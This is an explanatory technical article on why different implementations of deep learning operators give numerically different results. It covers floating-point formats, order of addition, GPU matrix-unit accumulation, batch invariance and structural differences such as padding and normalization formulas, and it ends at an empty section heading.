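# Numerical differences between implementations of deep learning operators, and their effect on model reliability

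## Floating-point numbers, operators and what it means for two results to agree

A trained neural network is a mathematical function. It consists of a long list of learned numbers, called parameters or weights, and a fixed sequence of steps that turn an input into scores for the possible answers. Computers cannot carry out those steps exactly, because they keep a limited number of digits of each intermediate result and round off the rest. Different software libraries, compilers and chips round at different points, so the same network gives slightly different scores depending on where and how it runs. Most of these differences are too small to change the answer, but a few do change it, and even the harmless ones make results harder to reproduce, test or audit.

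Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme (2023), in *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks*, show the effect with one image classifier on three processors. For one picture, two Intel processors gave the label "Shirt" with a confidence of 0.98742348, and an AMD processor gave "Shirt" with 0.98742346. For another picture, the Intel processors gave "Shirt" with 0.50000011, while the AMD processor gave "Coat" with 0.49999996. The second picture is an atypical input from earlier work on "boundary samples", which researchers craft to lie almost exactly between two labels. Across 75 hardware configurations, Schlögl and colleagues found up to 26 different sets of output scores for a single model and input, but the label rarely changed.

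### How a computer rounds

A floating-point number is written in scientific notation in base two. It has a sign, an exponent (the power of two) and a significand (the leading digits). For example, −192 is $-1 \times 2^{7} \times 1.5$. A format with more bits in the significand can represent numbers that are closer together. With $p$ significant bits, neighbouring numbers between 1 and 2 are $2^{1-p}$ apart, and the spacing doubles at every power of two.

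When the exact result of an operation falls between two neighbours, the hardware has to pick one. The usual rule takes the nearer one and breaks ties in favour of the one whose last bit is zero. The error is then at most half the local spacing. Relative to the number itself it never exceeds $u = 2^{-p}$, the unit roundoff. For a single addition this means

$$\mathrm{fl}(x+y) = (x+y)(1+\delta), \qquad |\delta| \le u,$$

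where fl stands for the computed result, provided that the result is neither too large nor too small for the format.

Most deep learning computation uses three floating-point formats. *Automated Numerical Stability Analysis of Deep Learning Operators* (Chen, 2026) lists the figures below, except for the spacing.

| Format | Total bits | Exponent bits | Significant bits | Unit roundoff | Spacing just above 1 | Decimal digits |
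|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fp32 | 32 | 8 | 24 | $2^{-24} \approx 6.0 \times 10^{-8}$ | $2^{-23}$ | about 7.2 |
| fp16 | 16 | 5 | 11 | $2^{-11} \approx 4.9 \times 10^{-4}$ | $2^{-10}$ | about 3.3 |
| bf16 | 16 | 8 | 8 | $2^{-8} \approx 3.9 \times 10^{-3}$ | $2^{-7}$ | about 2.4 |

The significant bits include a leading 1 that the formats don't store, because every normal number has it. Of the two 16-bit formats, bf16 has as many exponent bits as fp32 and so roughly the same range, while fp16 has a maximum of 65,504 but is eight times more precise. NVIDIA's graphics processors (GPUs) also use TF32, which combines the range of fp32 with the 11 significant bits of fp16. Researchers often use fp64, which has 53 significant bits, to approximate the exact answer. The common 8-bit formats have only three or four significant bits, and a 4-bit format has only sixteen bit patterns.

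Rounding makes the result of a sum depend on the order of its terms. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li et al., 2025) illustrates this with 0.0016 + 0.0027 + 1.0. In bf16, the two small numbers round to 0.00160217 and 0.00270081. The bf16 values just above 1 are $2^{-7}$ apart, so a result slightly over 1 rounds to 1.0 or 1.0078125, depending on which side of 1.00390625 it falls. Adding the two small numbers first and then 1.0 gives 1.0078125, while starting from 1.0 and adding them one at a time gives 1.0, because each addition is rounded back down.

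Adding the small terms first:

- 0.00160217 + 0.00270081 = 0.00430298, which bf16 happens to represent exactly.
- 0.00430298 + 1.0 = 1.00430298. This is above the dividing line and rounds to **1.0078125**.

Adding 0.0016 to 1.0 first:

- 0.00160217 + 1.0 = 1.00160217. This is below the line and rounds to 1.0.
- 1.0 + 0.00270081 = 1.00270081. This is also below the line and rounds to **1.0**.

Neither small term is large enough to move 1.0 to the next representable number, but their sum is. Floating-point addition is therefore not associative, meaning that $(a+b)+c$ need not equal $a+(b+c)$. Using more bits makes the differences smaller but does not eliminate them. In fp32 both orders of this sum agree, but the sum of 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2, also from Yuan and colleagues, still changes in its last bit with the order.

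The individual additions are not to blame. Under IEEE 754, the standard for floating-point arithmetic, a basic operation such as an addition or a square root has one correct result for a given format and rounding rule, and every compliant chip must return it. As NVIDIA points out in a white paper on the standard, two programs can obey it at every step and still disagree, because they carry out different steps. (The guarantee does not extend to functions such as the sine, or to the specialised matrix units on GPUs.)

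### From operators to an answer

A network chains together operators, which are single mathematical steps such as a matrix multiplication, a convolution (which slides a small filter over an image) or a normalization (which rescales a set of values). Chen describes the chain as a graph in which each node $v$ computes

$$x_v = f_v(x_{u_1}, \dots, x_{u_m}; \Theta_v)$$

from the outputs of earlier nodes and from its own parameters $\Theta_v$. Whatever error one node makes therefore becomes part of the input of the next.

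The last node produces the logits, one raw score $z_i$ for each possible answer. An operator called softmax turns them into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

An image classifier then returns the label with the highest probability. A language model picks a token (a word or part of a word), adds it to the text and runs again. Under greedy decoding, it always picks the most probable token. Softmax preserves the order of the logits, so the most probable answer is the one with the highest logit. Rounding can change which answer that is only if its effect is larger than the margin, the gap between the two highest logits.

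Yuan and colleagues show one such case in bf16. In one run, the two most likely next tokens were "know" at 49.75% and "have" at 43.91%. In another run of the same question, "have" was at 46.65% and "know" at 46.64%, and the two answers differed from that token on. The logit for "know" was about 0.125 higher than the logit for "have" in the first run and almost equal to it in the second. Bf16 numbers between 16 and 32 are exactly 0.125 apart, so if the logits were in that range, a change of one step in one of them would be enough to explain the difference.

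The definition of an operator leaves open how a program should compute it. Most of the research literature defines networks over the real numbers, as *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) notes, and real numbers never need rounding. In the specification of ONNX, an open format for exchanging models between tools, a model is a graph of calls to operators, and the same input is expected to give the same output. Yet the specification doesn't prescribe how to compute the operators, and it allows the software that runs the model to substitute its own optimized routine.

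A kernel is a routine that computes an operator on a given chip. One operator usually has many kernels. In PyTorch, a widely used deep learning library, the dispatcher sends an addition to a CPU kernel or a GPU kernel depending on where the data is stored, as PyTorch's *Registering a Dispatched Operator in C++* (2020) explains. A backend is the library or engine that supplies and selects kernels. PyTorch has four backends on NVIDIA GPUs for attention, the operator that a language model uses to relate each token to others in the text. According to PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026), there is no guarantee that the results of these backends match bit for bit, even for the same inputs in the same format.

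A kernel settles several things that the operator leaves open:

- the reduction order, in which it adds up many terms
- the accumulator, the register that holds the running sum, often in a wider format than the inputs
- the precision plan, meaning all the places where the computation rounds and the format it uses at each

*Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (2025), in which a model developer describes how it checks its operators, lists the same sources of discrepancy and adds different approximations for functions such as the exponential. The accumulator's precision alone can change the result of the sum above. If a kernel keeps the running total in fp32 and rounds to bf16 only at the end, both orders give 1.0078125.

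### Three kinds of agreement

Two results are bitwise identical if every bit is the same. People who call a system "deterministic" usually mean that its results are bitwise identical, but they may differ on which conditions must stay fixed.

**Run-to-run determinism** means that the same program, on the same machine and with the same inputs, gives bitwise identical results every time. In Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, multiplying the same two bf16 matrices on a GPU a thousand times gives the same product every time. Some GPU kernels add numbers in the order their parallel threads finish, which can vary between runs, but the kernels that a language model normally uses to produce text do not. Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026), in *Same Text, Different Prediction*, also got identical logits from their text classifiers whenever they repeated a run under the same conditions,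 on every configuration they tried. Schlögl and colleagues saw no variation between runs on ordinary processors, but 39 of their 99 GPU outputs varied because the library timed several convolution algorithms at the start of each session and kept whichever was fastest that time.

**Batch invariance** means that the result for one input does not depend on how many other inputs the machine processes with it. Implementations often lack this property, even though the rows of a matrix product are mathematically independent. According to PyTorch's *Numerical accuracy* (2021), the first matrix in a batched product need not be bitwise identical to the product of the first matrix from each batch, computed alone. Thinking Machines multiplied one row by a matrix, then multiplied 2,048 rows including that one by the same matrix, and found that entries in the shared row differed by as much as 1,669. This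 is an extreme case because the row's entries are all close to −1,000 and the matrix columns run from −1,000 to 1,000, so products as large as a million nearly cancel and the rounding errors are large relative to the result. The program is deterministic, so the discrepancy is the same on every run.

This combination explains why language models behind a public interface can give varying answers even under greedy decoding. The server groups requests that arrive together, and the size of the group depends on traffic. It would give the same answers to exactly the same set of requests, but a single user cannot control what others send. *BlockLock* (2026) studied this problem on three types of GPU. Repeated runs agreed completely when each request ran alone. When the researchers repeated a request alongside different requests under standard batching, the runs agreed fully in some conditions but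 not in others. As *LLM-42* (2026) explains, the kernel changes how it groups the additions for the request's own tokens, but the content of the other requests does not leak into the answer.

**Bitwise identity across machines** means that different chips give the same bits for the same model and input. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, tested this on three generations of NVIDIA GPU (the A100, L40S and H100). They ran fp32 matrix multiplications of seven shapes on identical inputs, using NVIDIA's own library. No shape gave the same bits on all three GPUs. When two GPUs' results differed, 88 to 99% of the output elements were different, though by at most about five millionths of the scale of the output. They then wrote kernels with a fixed reduction order, which gave identical bits on all three GPUs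 for all seven shapes.

An implementation can have one of these properties without the others. Cooper and colleagues observe, for example, that Thinking Machines' batch-invariant kernels still depend on the GPU's architecture. NVIDIA's routine for summing an array on a GPU lets programmers choose which guarantee they get. The setting `not_guaranteed` allows any order of addition, `run_to_run` fixes the result on one GPU, and `gpu_to_gpu` fixes it across GPUs. The default is `run_to_run`, and NVIDIA warns on its reference page that a different generation of GPU may then return a different sum. Terminology also varies between papers. Schlögl and colleagues, for instance, reserve "deterministic" for repeated runs on one platform and call inference "consistent" if it agrees across all platforms.

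Agreement on the final label is much weaker than any of these. Kasa and colleagues found settings that changed almost no labels but moved the class probabilities by tens of percentage points, which matters for any system that ranks or filters by score.

### Rounding, changed inputs and faults

When two deployments of a model disagree, rounding is only one of the possible reasons. Kasa and colleagues separate the possibilities by writing the model's output for a text $x$ in a serving context $c$ (the hardware, the batch, the software settings) as

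$$p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, c) = N\big(E_c(\theta, P_c(x))\big).$$

Here $P_c$ prepares the input, $E_c$ runs the network with parameters $\theta$, and $N$ turns the scores into probabilities. A numerical difference arises only in $E_c$. The network's input and the mathematics are the same, but the rounding differs, as in the bf16 sum.

A structural difference is a change in the mathematics or in the input that the model receives. Padding can cause one, although it looks like an implementation detail. Software that processes several texts at once pads the shorter ones to a common width with dummy tokens. If the padding goes on the left and the software numbers positions by column, a text of $L$ tokens in a row of width $T$ gets the positions $T-L$ to $T-1$. Five tokens sit at positions 3 to 7 in a row 8 wide, and at 11 to 15 in a row 16 wide. Many models add a learned vector for each position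 to the token, so the network receives a different input even though the text is the same. For classifiers of this kind based on the GPT-2 language model, Kasa and colleagues found that changing the width altered the label in about one comparison in five. Numbering the real tokens from 0 to $L-1$ removed the effect.

Structural differences can be mistaken for hardware effects. Cooper and colleagues noticed that the standard prompt template of Llama 3.2, one of the models they tested, inserts the date. When a series of tests ran past midnight, runs that were meant to be identical had different prompts. This alone caused apparent divergence between GPUs on up to 37.6% of prompts where there would otherwise have been none, until the researchers held the date constant.

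A fault is an error in a kernel, a compiler or a conversion that goes beyond the rounding its precision plan allows. A kernel that skips the last term of a sum whenever the length is not a multiple of its block size has a fault, however small the missing term. So does a kernel that reads memory before anything has written to it. Some PyTorch functions reserve memory without filling it, and a computation that reads this memory before it is filled uses arbitrary values.

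The output alone does not always show which kind of difference is present. For example, 1.0 is a valid result for the bf16 sum if the plan is to round to bf16 after every addition. But if the plan is to accumulate in fp32 and round once at the end, the only valid result is 1.0078125, and a kernel that returns 1.0 has a fault.

### Agreement and accuracy

When two results differ, often neither is right, and neither is a degraded version of the other. Thinking Machines took eight numbers whose exact sum is zero, shuffled them 10,000 times and added them up in each order, which produced 102 different totals. The lowest was about $-8.3 \times 10^{-17}$ and the highest about $+8.3 \times 10^{-17}$, equally far from the exact sum.

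The same holds for full-sized operators. Cooper and colleagues compared both their fixed-order kernels and the vendor's kernels with an fp64 reference, and both had relative errors of around $10^{-7}$. The fixed-order kernels made results agree across GPUs but did not make them noticeably more accurate. For the same reason, NVIDIA warns programmers moving code from a CPU to a GPU that a difference between the two results is not necessarily evidence of an error on the GPU.

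Agreement also does not show that a result is accurate. If two machines add 0.0016 to 1.0 first in bf16, their results will agree to the last bit, but both will be 1.0 when the exact sum is 1.0043.

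## How two correct versions of an operator come to compute different numbers

Most of the arithmetic in a neural network consists of dot products. A kernel multiplies two lists of $n$ numbers pairwise and adds up the products:

$$s = \sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i y_i.$$

Every entry of a matrix product and every output of a convolution is a dot product, $s = \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i b_i$. In a large language model, $n$ is usually in the thousands. The formula fixes the value of $s$ over the real numbers, but not the order in which a kernel adds the terms or the places where it rounds.

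### The order of addition

The simplest kernel keeps one running sum and adds the products to it one at a time. Modern chips can do many additions at once, so fast kernels usually keep several partial sums.

- A tree adds neighbouring products in pairs, then adds the pair totals in pairs, and so on.
- A tiled kernel works through the list in blocks that fit into the chip's fast memory.
- A split sum, which GPU programmers call split-K, gives separate stretches of the list to different groups of processors and adds their totals at the end.

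All of these perform $n-1$ additions, but they produce different partial sums with different rounding errors, as in the bf16 sum of 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0.

Libraries rarely document the order in which they add numbers. *Revealing Floating-Point Accumulation Orders in Software/Hardware Implementations* (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2024) presents FPRev, a program that recovers this order from the outputs alone. FPRev sets one input to a number $M$ so large that adding 1 leaves it unchanged, another to $-M$, and all the others to 1. Any 1 added to $M$ or $-M$ before the two cancel is lost, so the output is the number of 1s added afterwards. For the input $M, 1, -M, 1$, a sequential kernel returns 1, because only the last 1 survives. A kernel that adds neighbours in pairs returns 0, because both 1s are lost. By moving $M$ and $-M$ to other positions, FPRev can reconstruct the whole order.

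Xie and colleagues examined the order in which NumPy, the standard Python library for numerical work on CPUs, adds numbers. NumPy sums fewer than 8 numbers sequentially. For 8 to 128 numbers, it keeps eight running sums, each taking every eighth number, and then combines the eight in pairs. This order was the same on all three CPUs they tested. For a small matrix-vector product, however, NumPy kept two running sums on two of the CPUs and only one on the third. Across three generations of NVIDIA GPU, PyTorch likewise used the same order for plain sums but not for matrix products.

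### How large the error of a dot product can be

Each product passes through at most $n$ roundings on its way to the total. If $\hat s$ is the computed value and $nu < 1$, this gives the classical bound

$$|\hat s - s| \le \frac{nu}{1-nu}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |x_i y_i|,$$

which holds for every order of addition. The error comes close to this bound only if nearly all the roundings have the largest possible size and push in the same direction.

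Higham and Mary (2019), in *A New Approach to Probabilistic Rounding Error Analysis*, model the rounding errors as independent random variables with mean zero. Some errors then cancel others, as the steps of a random walk do, and the total grows with $\sqrt n$ instead of $n$. For any $\lambda > 0$, they prove that

$$|\hat s - s| \le \left[\exp\left(\lambda\sqrt n\,u + \frac{nu^2}{1-u}\right) - 1\right]\sum_{i=1}^{n} |x_i y_i|$$

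with probability at least $1 - 2n\exp(-\lambda^2(1-u)^2/2)$. When $\sqrt n\,u$ is small, the factor in brackets is about $\lambda\sqrt n\,u$. This bound also holds for any order.

For $n = 4096$, $\sqrt n$ is 64. The table gives the number that multiplies $\sum|x_i y_i|$ in the error bound when a kernel does all its arithmetic in one format. With $\lambda = 6$, the probabilistic bound holds with probability above 99.98% in both formats.

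| Format | Worst case, about $nu$ | Typical scale, $\sqrt n\,u$ | Probabilistic bound, $\lambda = 6$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| fp32 | $2^{-12} \approx 2.4 \times 10^{-4}$ | $2^{-18} \approx 3.8 \times 10^{-6}$ | $2.3 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| bf16 | $nu = 16$, so the bound does not apply | $2^{-2} = 0.25$ | 3.8 |

The bf16 bound is useless, since a kernel that always returned zero would satisfy a bound with a factor of 1. This is a good reason to keep the running sum in fp32 even when the inputs are in bf16, as most kernels do. The final rounding to bf16 is then usually the largest source of error. It can change the result by one part in 256, while the accumulated fp32 error is typically about four millionths of $\sum|x_i y_i|$.

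In Higham and Mary's experiments on random and real-life matrices, the probabilistic bound was often much smaller than the classical one and could grow with $n$ at the right rate. But it can fail when rounding errors repeat. In *Beyond atol and rtol*, Shi (2026) rounds $1 + 3 \cdot 2^{-9}$ to bf16, multiplies 4,096 ones by the result, and adds up the products. Each product has the same rounding error of $2^{-9}$, so the total error is exactly 8. A model that treats the errors as independent gives a bound of 1.42.

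Both bounds are proportional to $\sum |x_i y_i|$, and not to the result. Dividing by $|s|$ gives the relative error:

$$\frac{|\hat s - s|}{|s|} \le (\text{factor}) \times \frac{\sum|x_i y_i|}{\left|\sum x_i y_i\right|}.$$

When the positive and negative products in a dot product nearly cancel, their sum can be arbitrarily close to zero while the rounding errors stay the same size, so the relative error has no upper limit. In fp32, for example, $2^{24} + 1$ rounds to $2^{24}$, so adding $2^{24}$, 1 and $-2^{24}$ from left to right gives 0, although the exact answer is 1. For a dot product with $n = 4096$ in which the absolute values of the products add up to a million times the size of the result, the typical fp32 error scale is nearly four times the result, so two correct kernels can return results with opposite signs.

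### Fused multiply-add

Many processors have a fused multiply-add (FMA) instruction, which computes $xy + z$ and rounds once, at the end, whereas a separate multiplication and addition round twice. Take $x = y = 1 + 2^{-12}$ and $z = -(1 + 2^{-11})$ in fp32. The exact product $xy$ is $1 + 2^{-11} + 2^{-24}$. A separate multiplication rounds it to $1 + 2^{-11}$, and adding $z$ gives 0. The FMA keeps the last term and returns the exact answer, $2^{-24}$.

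In a dot product, the roundings that FMA skips would add an error of at most about $u\sum|x_i y_i|$, a small part of the classical error bound of $nu\sum|x_i y_i|$. If the inputs are in fp16 or bf16 and the sum is in fp32, FMA normally makes no difference, because the product of two significands of at most 11 bits has at most 22 bits and fits into fp32 without rounding.

### Inside the matrix units

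GPUs do most of their matrix multiplication in dedicated units, which NVIDIA calls tensor cores and AMD calls matrix cores. NVIDIA's documentation specifies that these units accumulate with at least fp32 precision when the output is fp32, but it does not specify the order of the additions or how they are rounded. IEEE 754 does not prescribe the order or the points at which to round for sums of many terms either. Fasi, Higham and colleagues (*Numerical behavior of NVIDIA tensor cores*, 2021) therefore worked out the behaviour of three GPU generations by testing them on inputs for which different designs would give different outputs.

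For 16-bit inputs, a tensor core adds a block of products to the running sum as follows:

1. It multiplies the inputs exactly.
2. It finds the largest exponent among the products and the running sum.
3. It shifts every term to that exponent and drops the bits beyond a fixed position.
4. It adds the shortened terms as if they were integers, so the order within the block does not matter.
5. It converts the total to fp32, cutting off any extra bits, and uses it as the running sum for the next block.

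The block size and the number of bits vary from chip to chip. *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (Khattak and Mikaitis, 2025) describes software models of 11 NVIDIA GPUs, which were corrected until they matched the hardware on large sets of random inputs. *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* (Khattak, Mikaitis and Graziani, 2026) does the same for three generations of AMD GPUs. Xie and colleagues had already found the same NVIDIA block sizes with FPRev.

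The table shows the behaviour for fp16 inputs and fp32 output. The last two columns give the results of two sums, calculated from these models. Sum A adds the products 1, $2^{-24}$ and $2^{-24}$, and sum B adds four products of $2^{-25}$ to a running sum of 1. The exact answer to both is $1 + 2^{-23}$, which fp32 can represent.

| GPU | Products per block | How the unit adds them | Sum A | Sum B |
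|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA V100 | 4 | keeps 23 fractional bits, drops the rest | 1 | 1 |
| NVIDIA A100, L40S | 8 | keeps 24 | $1 + 2^{-23}$ | 1 |
| NVIDIA H100, B200 | 16 | keeps 25 | $1 + 2^{-23}$ | $1 + 2^{-23}$ |
| AMD MI100 | 4 | adds exactly, then rounds to nearest | $1 + 2^{-23}$ | $1 + 2^{-23}$ |
| AMD MI250 | 4 | adds in pairs, rounding each sum to nearest | 1 | $1 + 2^{-23}$ |
| AMD MI300X | 8 | keeps 24 for the products, then adds the running sum | $1 + 2^{-23}$ | $1 + 2^{-23}$ |

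These differences are in the last bit of an fp32 number, and later rounding to bf16 usually hides them. According to Khattak and colleagues, software settings cannot remove them because programmers cannot change how the unit aligns and rounds its terms.

*An SMT Formalization of Mixed-Precision Matrix Multiplication* (2025) found that tensor cores follow none of the IEEE rounding rules, although Fasi and colleagues had concluded that the cores round towards zero. On the two oldest generations, adding 2 and $-2^{-40}$ gives 2, whereas rounding the exact sum towards zero would give the next number below 2. This happens because the hardware shifts out all the bits of the small term before the addition.

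The result can also depend on which factors a product comes from. On the V100, Khattak and Mikaitis added two products of $2^{-23}$ to a product of 2.25. The answer was $2.25 + 2^{-22}$ when the 2.25 came from 1.5 × 1.5, but 2.25 when it came from 1 × 2.25. The unit multiplies the significands and adds the exponents without normalizing the result, so 1.5 × 1.5 keeps the exponent 0, while 1 × 2.25 has the exponent 1, which shifts the small terms out of range.

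Fasi and colleagues noticed that a larger input can give a smaller sum. If a V100 adds four products of $2^{-24}$ to a running sum of 1, it drops all four and returns 1. If the running sum is $1 - 2^{-24}$, its exponent is one lower, so the V100 keeps the products and returns $1 + 2^{-23}$.

Truncation also undermines the $\sqrt n$ bound. Bhola and Duraisamy (2024) note in *Bias- and Variance-Aware Probabilistic Rounding Error Analysis for Floating-Point Arithmetic* that probabilistic results typically assume rounding errors with mean zero. Truncation violates this assumption in a sum of positive terms, where the errors all have the same sign. Shi measured a bias towards zero in matrix products on both an A100 and a newer Blackwell GPU, and uses a worst-case bound instead for units with this bias. With blocks of 16 and $n = 4096$, this bound is about $5.5 \times 10^{-4} \sum|x_i y_i|$, a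 little over twice the classical bound for fp32.

The effect is much larger with 8-bit inputs. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), which covers a large language model trained partly in fp8, reports that NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs (such as the H100) align 32 products at a time and keep only the highest 14 bits of each. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) gives the width as 13 fraction bits, which excludes the leading 1, and Khattak and Mikaitis also measured 13. Adding a block of 32 products of $2^{-14}$ each to a running sum of 1 should give 1.00195. The H100 leaves the sum at 1, but the B200 gets the correct result because it keeps 25 fraction bits for fp8.

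DeepSeek's engineers worked around the problem by moving the partial sum out of the tensor core after every 128 products and adding it to an fp32 total in the GPU's ordinary arithmetic units. In their report, they call this a compromise and ask for wider accumulators in future chips. Khattak and Mikaitis found that one fp8 instruction on the same GPU, the H100, also avoids the problem by converting the inputs to fp16 and using the fp16 unit, which keeps 25 fractional bits. The precision of an fp8 product on an H100 therefore depends on which instruction the kernel uses.

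Extreme values can cause a bigger discrepancy than any rounding does. If two products of bf16 numbers are too large for fp32 but cancel exactly, the MI100 returns 0, because it holds products in full until the end. The MI250 and MI300X treat each product as infinite and return "not a number".

### Rounding between steps

Kernels also differ in where they convert an intermediate result to a narrower format. RMSNorm, a normalization that many language models use, divides each entry of a row by the row's root mean square and multiplies it by a learned weight:

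$$y_i = w_i \cdot \frac{x_i}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_j x_j^2 + \epsilon}}.$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. Liger-Kernel, an open-source library of GPU kernels, offers two options for the precision of the last multiplication, as Shi describes. A kernel can round the normalized entry to bf16 and then multiply by the weight, or multiply by the weight in fp32 and round only the final result.

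Suppose that the normalized entry is 1.0115 and the weight is 1.25:

- If the kernel rounds first, 1.0115 becomes 1.0078125. The product is 1.25977, which rounds to **1.2578125**.
- If the kernel applies the weight first, the product is 1.264375, which rounds to **1.265625**.

The results differ by one bf16 step, or about 0.6%. In general, the extra rounding raises the largest possible error from about 0.4% to about 0.8%. Both plans are legitimate, and a model may have been trained with either.

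Rounding more often can cause a larger error when large terms cancel. For one entry of an RMSNorm gradient, Shi obtained 0.00146491 in fp64 and 0.00146484 from Liger's kernel, which uses fp32 internally and returns bf16. PyTorch's bf16 computation gave 0.0018158, 24% above the fp64 value.

Some of these conversions are easy to overlook. A split-K kernel that stores its partial sums in bf16 adds a rounding for each one, so it differs from other kernels in more than its order of addition. Khattak and colleagues showed that an MI300X instruction that accepts fp32 inputs cuts them to 11 significant bits before multiplying. Frameworks also automatically raise the precision of selected computations. Chen cites a comparison in which TensorFlow's operators showed more floating-point errors than PyTorch's when the implementations left out these conversions.

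### Exponentials, divisions and square roots

Softmax uses exponentials and division, and normalizations use a square root. GPU kernels often approximate all three for speed, although IEEE 754 defines correctly rounded division and square root.

Triton, a widely used language for writing GPU kernels, computes an fp32 exponential as a power of two:

$$e^z = 2^{z \log_2 e}.$$

Rounding the product $z \log_2 e$ changes the exponent by up to $u|z|\log_2 e$, which gives the result a relative error of up to about $u|z|$. Shi allows a relative error of $4u$ for an accurate library exponential and $(4 + 2|z|)u$ for Triton's fast one. At $z = -20$, these limits are $2.4 \times 10^{-7}$ for the library exponential and $2.6 \times 10^{-6}$ for Triton's. Shi allows $4u$ for fast division, compared with $u$ for correctly rounded division. All these limits for fast operations are deliberately generous,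 and actual errors can be much smaller.

Errors of this size rarely matter on their own in a bf16 model, since the unit roundoff of bf16 is 65,536 times that of fp32. They change a stored value only if it is close to a rounding boundary. But cancellation can make the relative error large. GELU, a function that many networks apply between matrix products, is often computed as $0.5z(1 + \tanh(\cdot))$ or the equivalent with the error function. For negative $z$, the bracket subtracts two nearly equal numbers. At $z = -5$ the true value is about $-1.4 \times 10^{-6}$, while Shi's limit on the error is $2.4 \times 10^{-6}$. The computed value may have no correct digits, but it is so close to zero that the error will seldom have a noticeable effect on later computations.

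### Different algorithms for the same operator

Kernels can also use different formulas that are equal over the real numbers. In *MLPerf Training Benchmark*, Mattson, Cheng and colleagues (2019) count roughly ten convolution algorithms in one version of cuDNN, NVIDIA's library of deep learning kernels. Some turn the convolution into a matrix product, and others use Fourier transforms or Winograd's method, which needs fewer multiplications.

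The smallest useful case of Winograd's method slides a filter of three weights $g_0, g_1, g_2$ over four inputs $d_0, \dots, d_3$. A direct kernel computes the first output as $d_0g_0 + d_1g_1 + d_2g_2$. Winograd's method computes it as

$$(d_0 - d_2)g_0 + \tfrac12(d_1 + d_2)(g_0 + g_1 + g_2) + \tfrac12(d_2 - d_1)(g_0 - g_1 + g_2).$$

Winograd's method computes the first output from three products and reuses two of them for the second, so the two outputs take four multiplications instead of six. The formula adds terms that cancel in exact arithmetic, but not always in floating point. With the filter (1, 0, 0) and the inputs 0.1, 0, 1000 and 0, the direct kernel returns 0.1 in fp32, since the input 1000 has a weight of zero and should not affect this output. Winograd's method first computes 0.1 − 1000, which rounds to −999.900024, and then adds 500 twice, giving 0.099976, an error of 0.024%.

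Fourier convolution has a similar weakness. It transforms the inputs and the filter, multiplies the transformed values, and transforms the result back. Each transformed value mixes all the inputs in a tile, so a large input can cause rounding errors in outputs whose exact values do not depend on it.

For attention, the main choice is between an ordinary and a tiled algorithm. Attention gives each earlier token $j$ a score $s_j$, turns the scores into weights with softmax and takes the weighted average of the tokens' value vectors $v_j$. An ordinary kernel computes all the scores before it does anything else. A tiled kernel works through the tokens in blocks and never stores the full list. It keeps the highest score so far, $m$, together with a running total $\ell$ and a running output $o$. If a new block raises the highest score to $m'$, the kernel rescales what it has:

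$$\ell \leftarrow e^{m-m'}\ell + \sum_{j} e^{s_j - m'}, \qquad o \leftarrow e^{m-m'}o + \sum_{j} e^{s_j-m'}v_j,$$

where the sums run over the new block. At the end it returns $o/\ell$. The rescaling factors cancel over the real numbers, but each one brings another approximate exponential and more roundings.

The two algorithms may also round the weights at different stages. For three tokens with equal scores and a value of 1 each, the exact average is 1. An ordinary kernel that stores its weights in bf16 rounds 1/3 to 0.333984, which gives a weighted sum of 1.00195. A tiled kernel that stores the weights before dividing by their sum has three weights of exactly 1, and 3/3 is 1. With other scores, the tiled kernel would also have rounding errors.

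### Differences that are not rounding

Frameworks sometimes use formulas that look interchangeable but give different results even in exact arithmetic. Higher precision shrinks rounding differences but does not reduce these structural differences.

During training, many optimizers use momentum, which moves a weight $w$ by a running combination of past gradients. Mattson and colleagues describe two versions, where $g$ is the gradient, $\eta$ the learning rate and $\alpha$ a constant. The older framework Caffe computes $m \leftarrow \alpha m + \eta g$ and then $w \leftarrow w - m$. PyTorch and TensorFlow compute $m \leftarrow \alpha m + g$ and then $w \leftarrow w - \eta m$. The two agree as long as $\eta$ stays constant. If $\alpha$ is 0.9, every gradient is 1, and $\eta$ drops from 0.1 to 0.01 after the first step, then in the second step Caffe moves the weight by 0.1 and PyTorch by 0.019.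 According to Mattson and colleagues, the difference is tiny in many cases, but it can hinder training with large batches.

Convolutions often pad the edges of the input with zeros, and PyTorch and TensorFlow interpret asymmetric padding differently. For example, a filter of width 3 might move two places at a time over the row 1, 2, 3, 4. It covers (1, 2, 3) and (3, 4, 0) if one zero is added on the right, but (0, 1, 2) and (2, 3, 4) if one zero is added on each side. Both versions produce two outputs, so the shape of the result doesn't show the difference.

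Implementations of a normalization can differ in where they add $\epsilon$. One may divide by $\sqrt{q + \epsilon}$ and another by $\sqrt q + \epsilon$, where $q$ is the mean square of the row. With $\epsilon = 10^{-6}$ and $q = 1$, the results differ by about $5 \times 10^{-7}$, far less than the rounding error of bf16. With $q = 10^{-6}$, the first version multiplies the row by 707 and the second by 999. Shi also found that a misplaced $\epsilon$ caused an error that was invisible on ordinary rows and very large on rows whose mean square was close to $\epsilon$.

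The tanh version of GELU approximates the error-function version. At $z = -1$, the tanh version gives −0.15881 and the error-function version gives −0.15866, a gap thousands of times larger than an fp32 rounding error.

A structural difference may be noticed only when the hardware changes, when rounding seems the most obvious cause. Before the official start of a large training run, the developers of TeleChat3 saw the losses diverge substantially between different hardware platforms. They then aligned the model, optimizer settings, weights, data and precision settings, and compared the forward and backward passes. The initial loss matched, which ruled out the forward computation as the cause, but the backward pass did not match. *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* traces the divergence to differences in how the frameworks applied weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each step.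 After the developers corrected this, the loss curves agreed.

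## What decides which version of an operator runs

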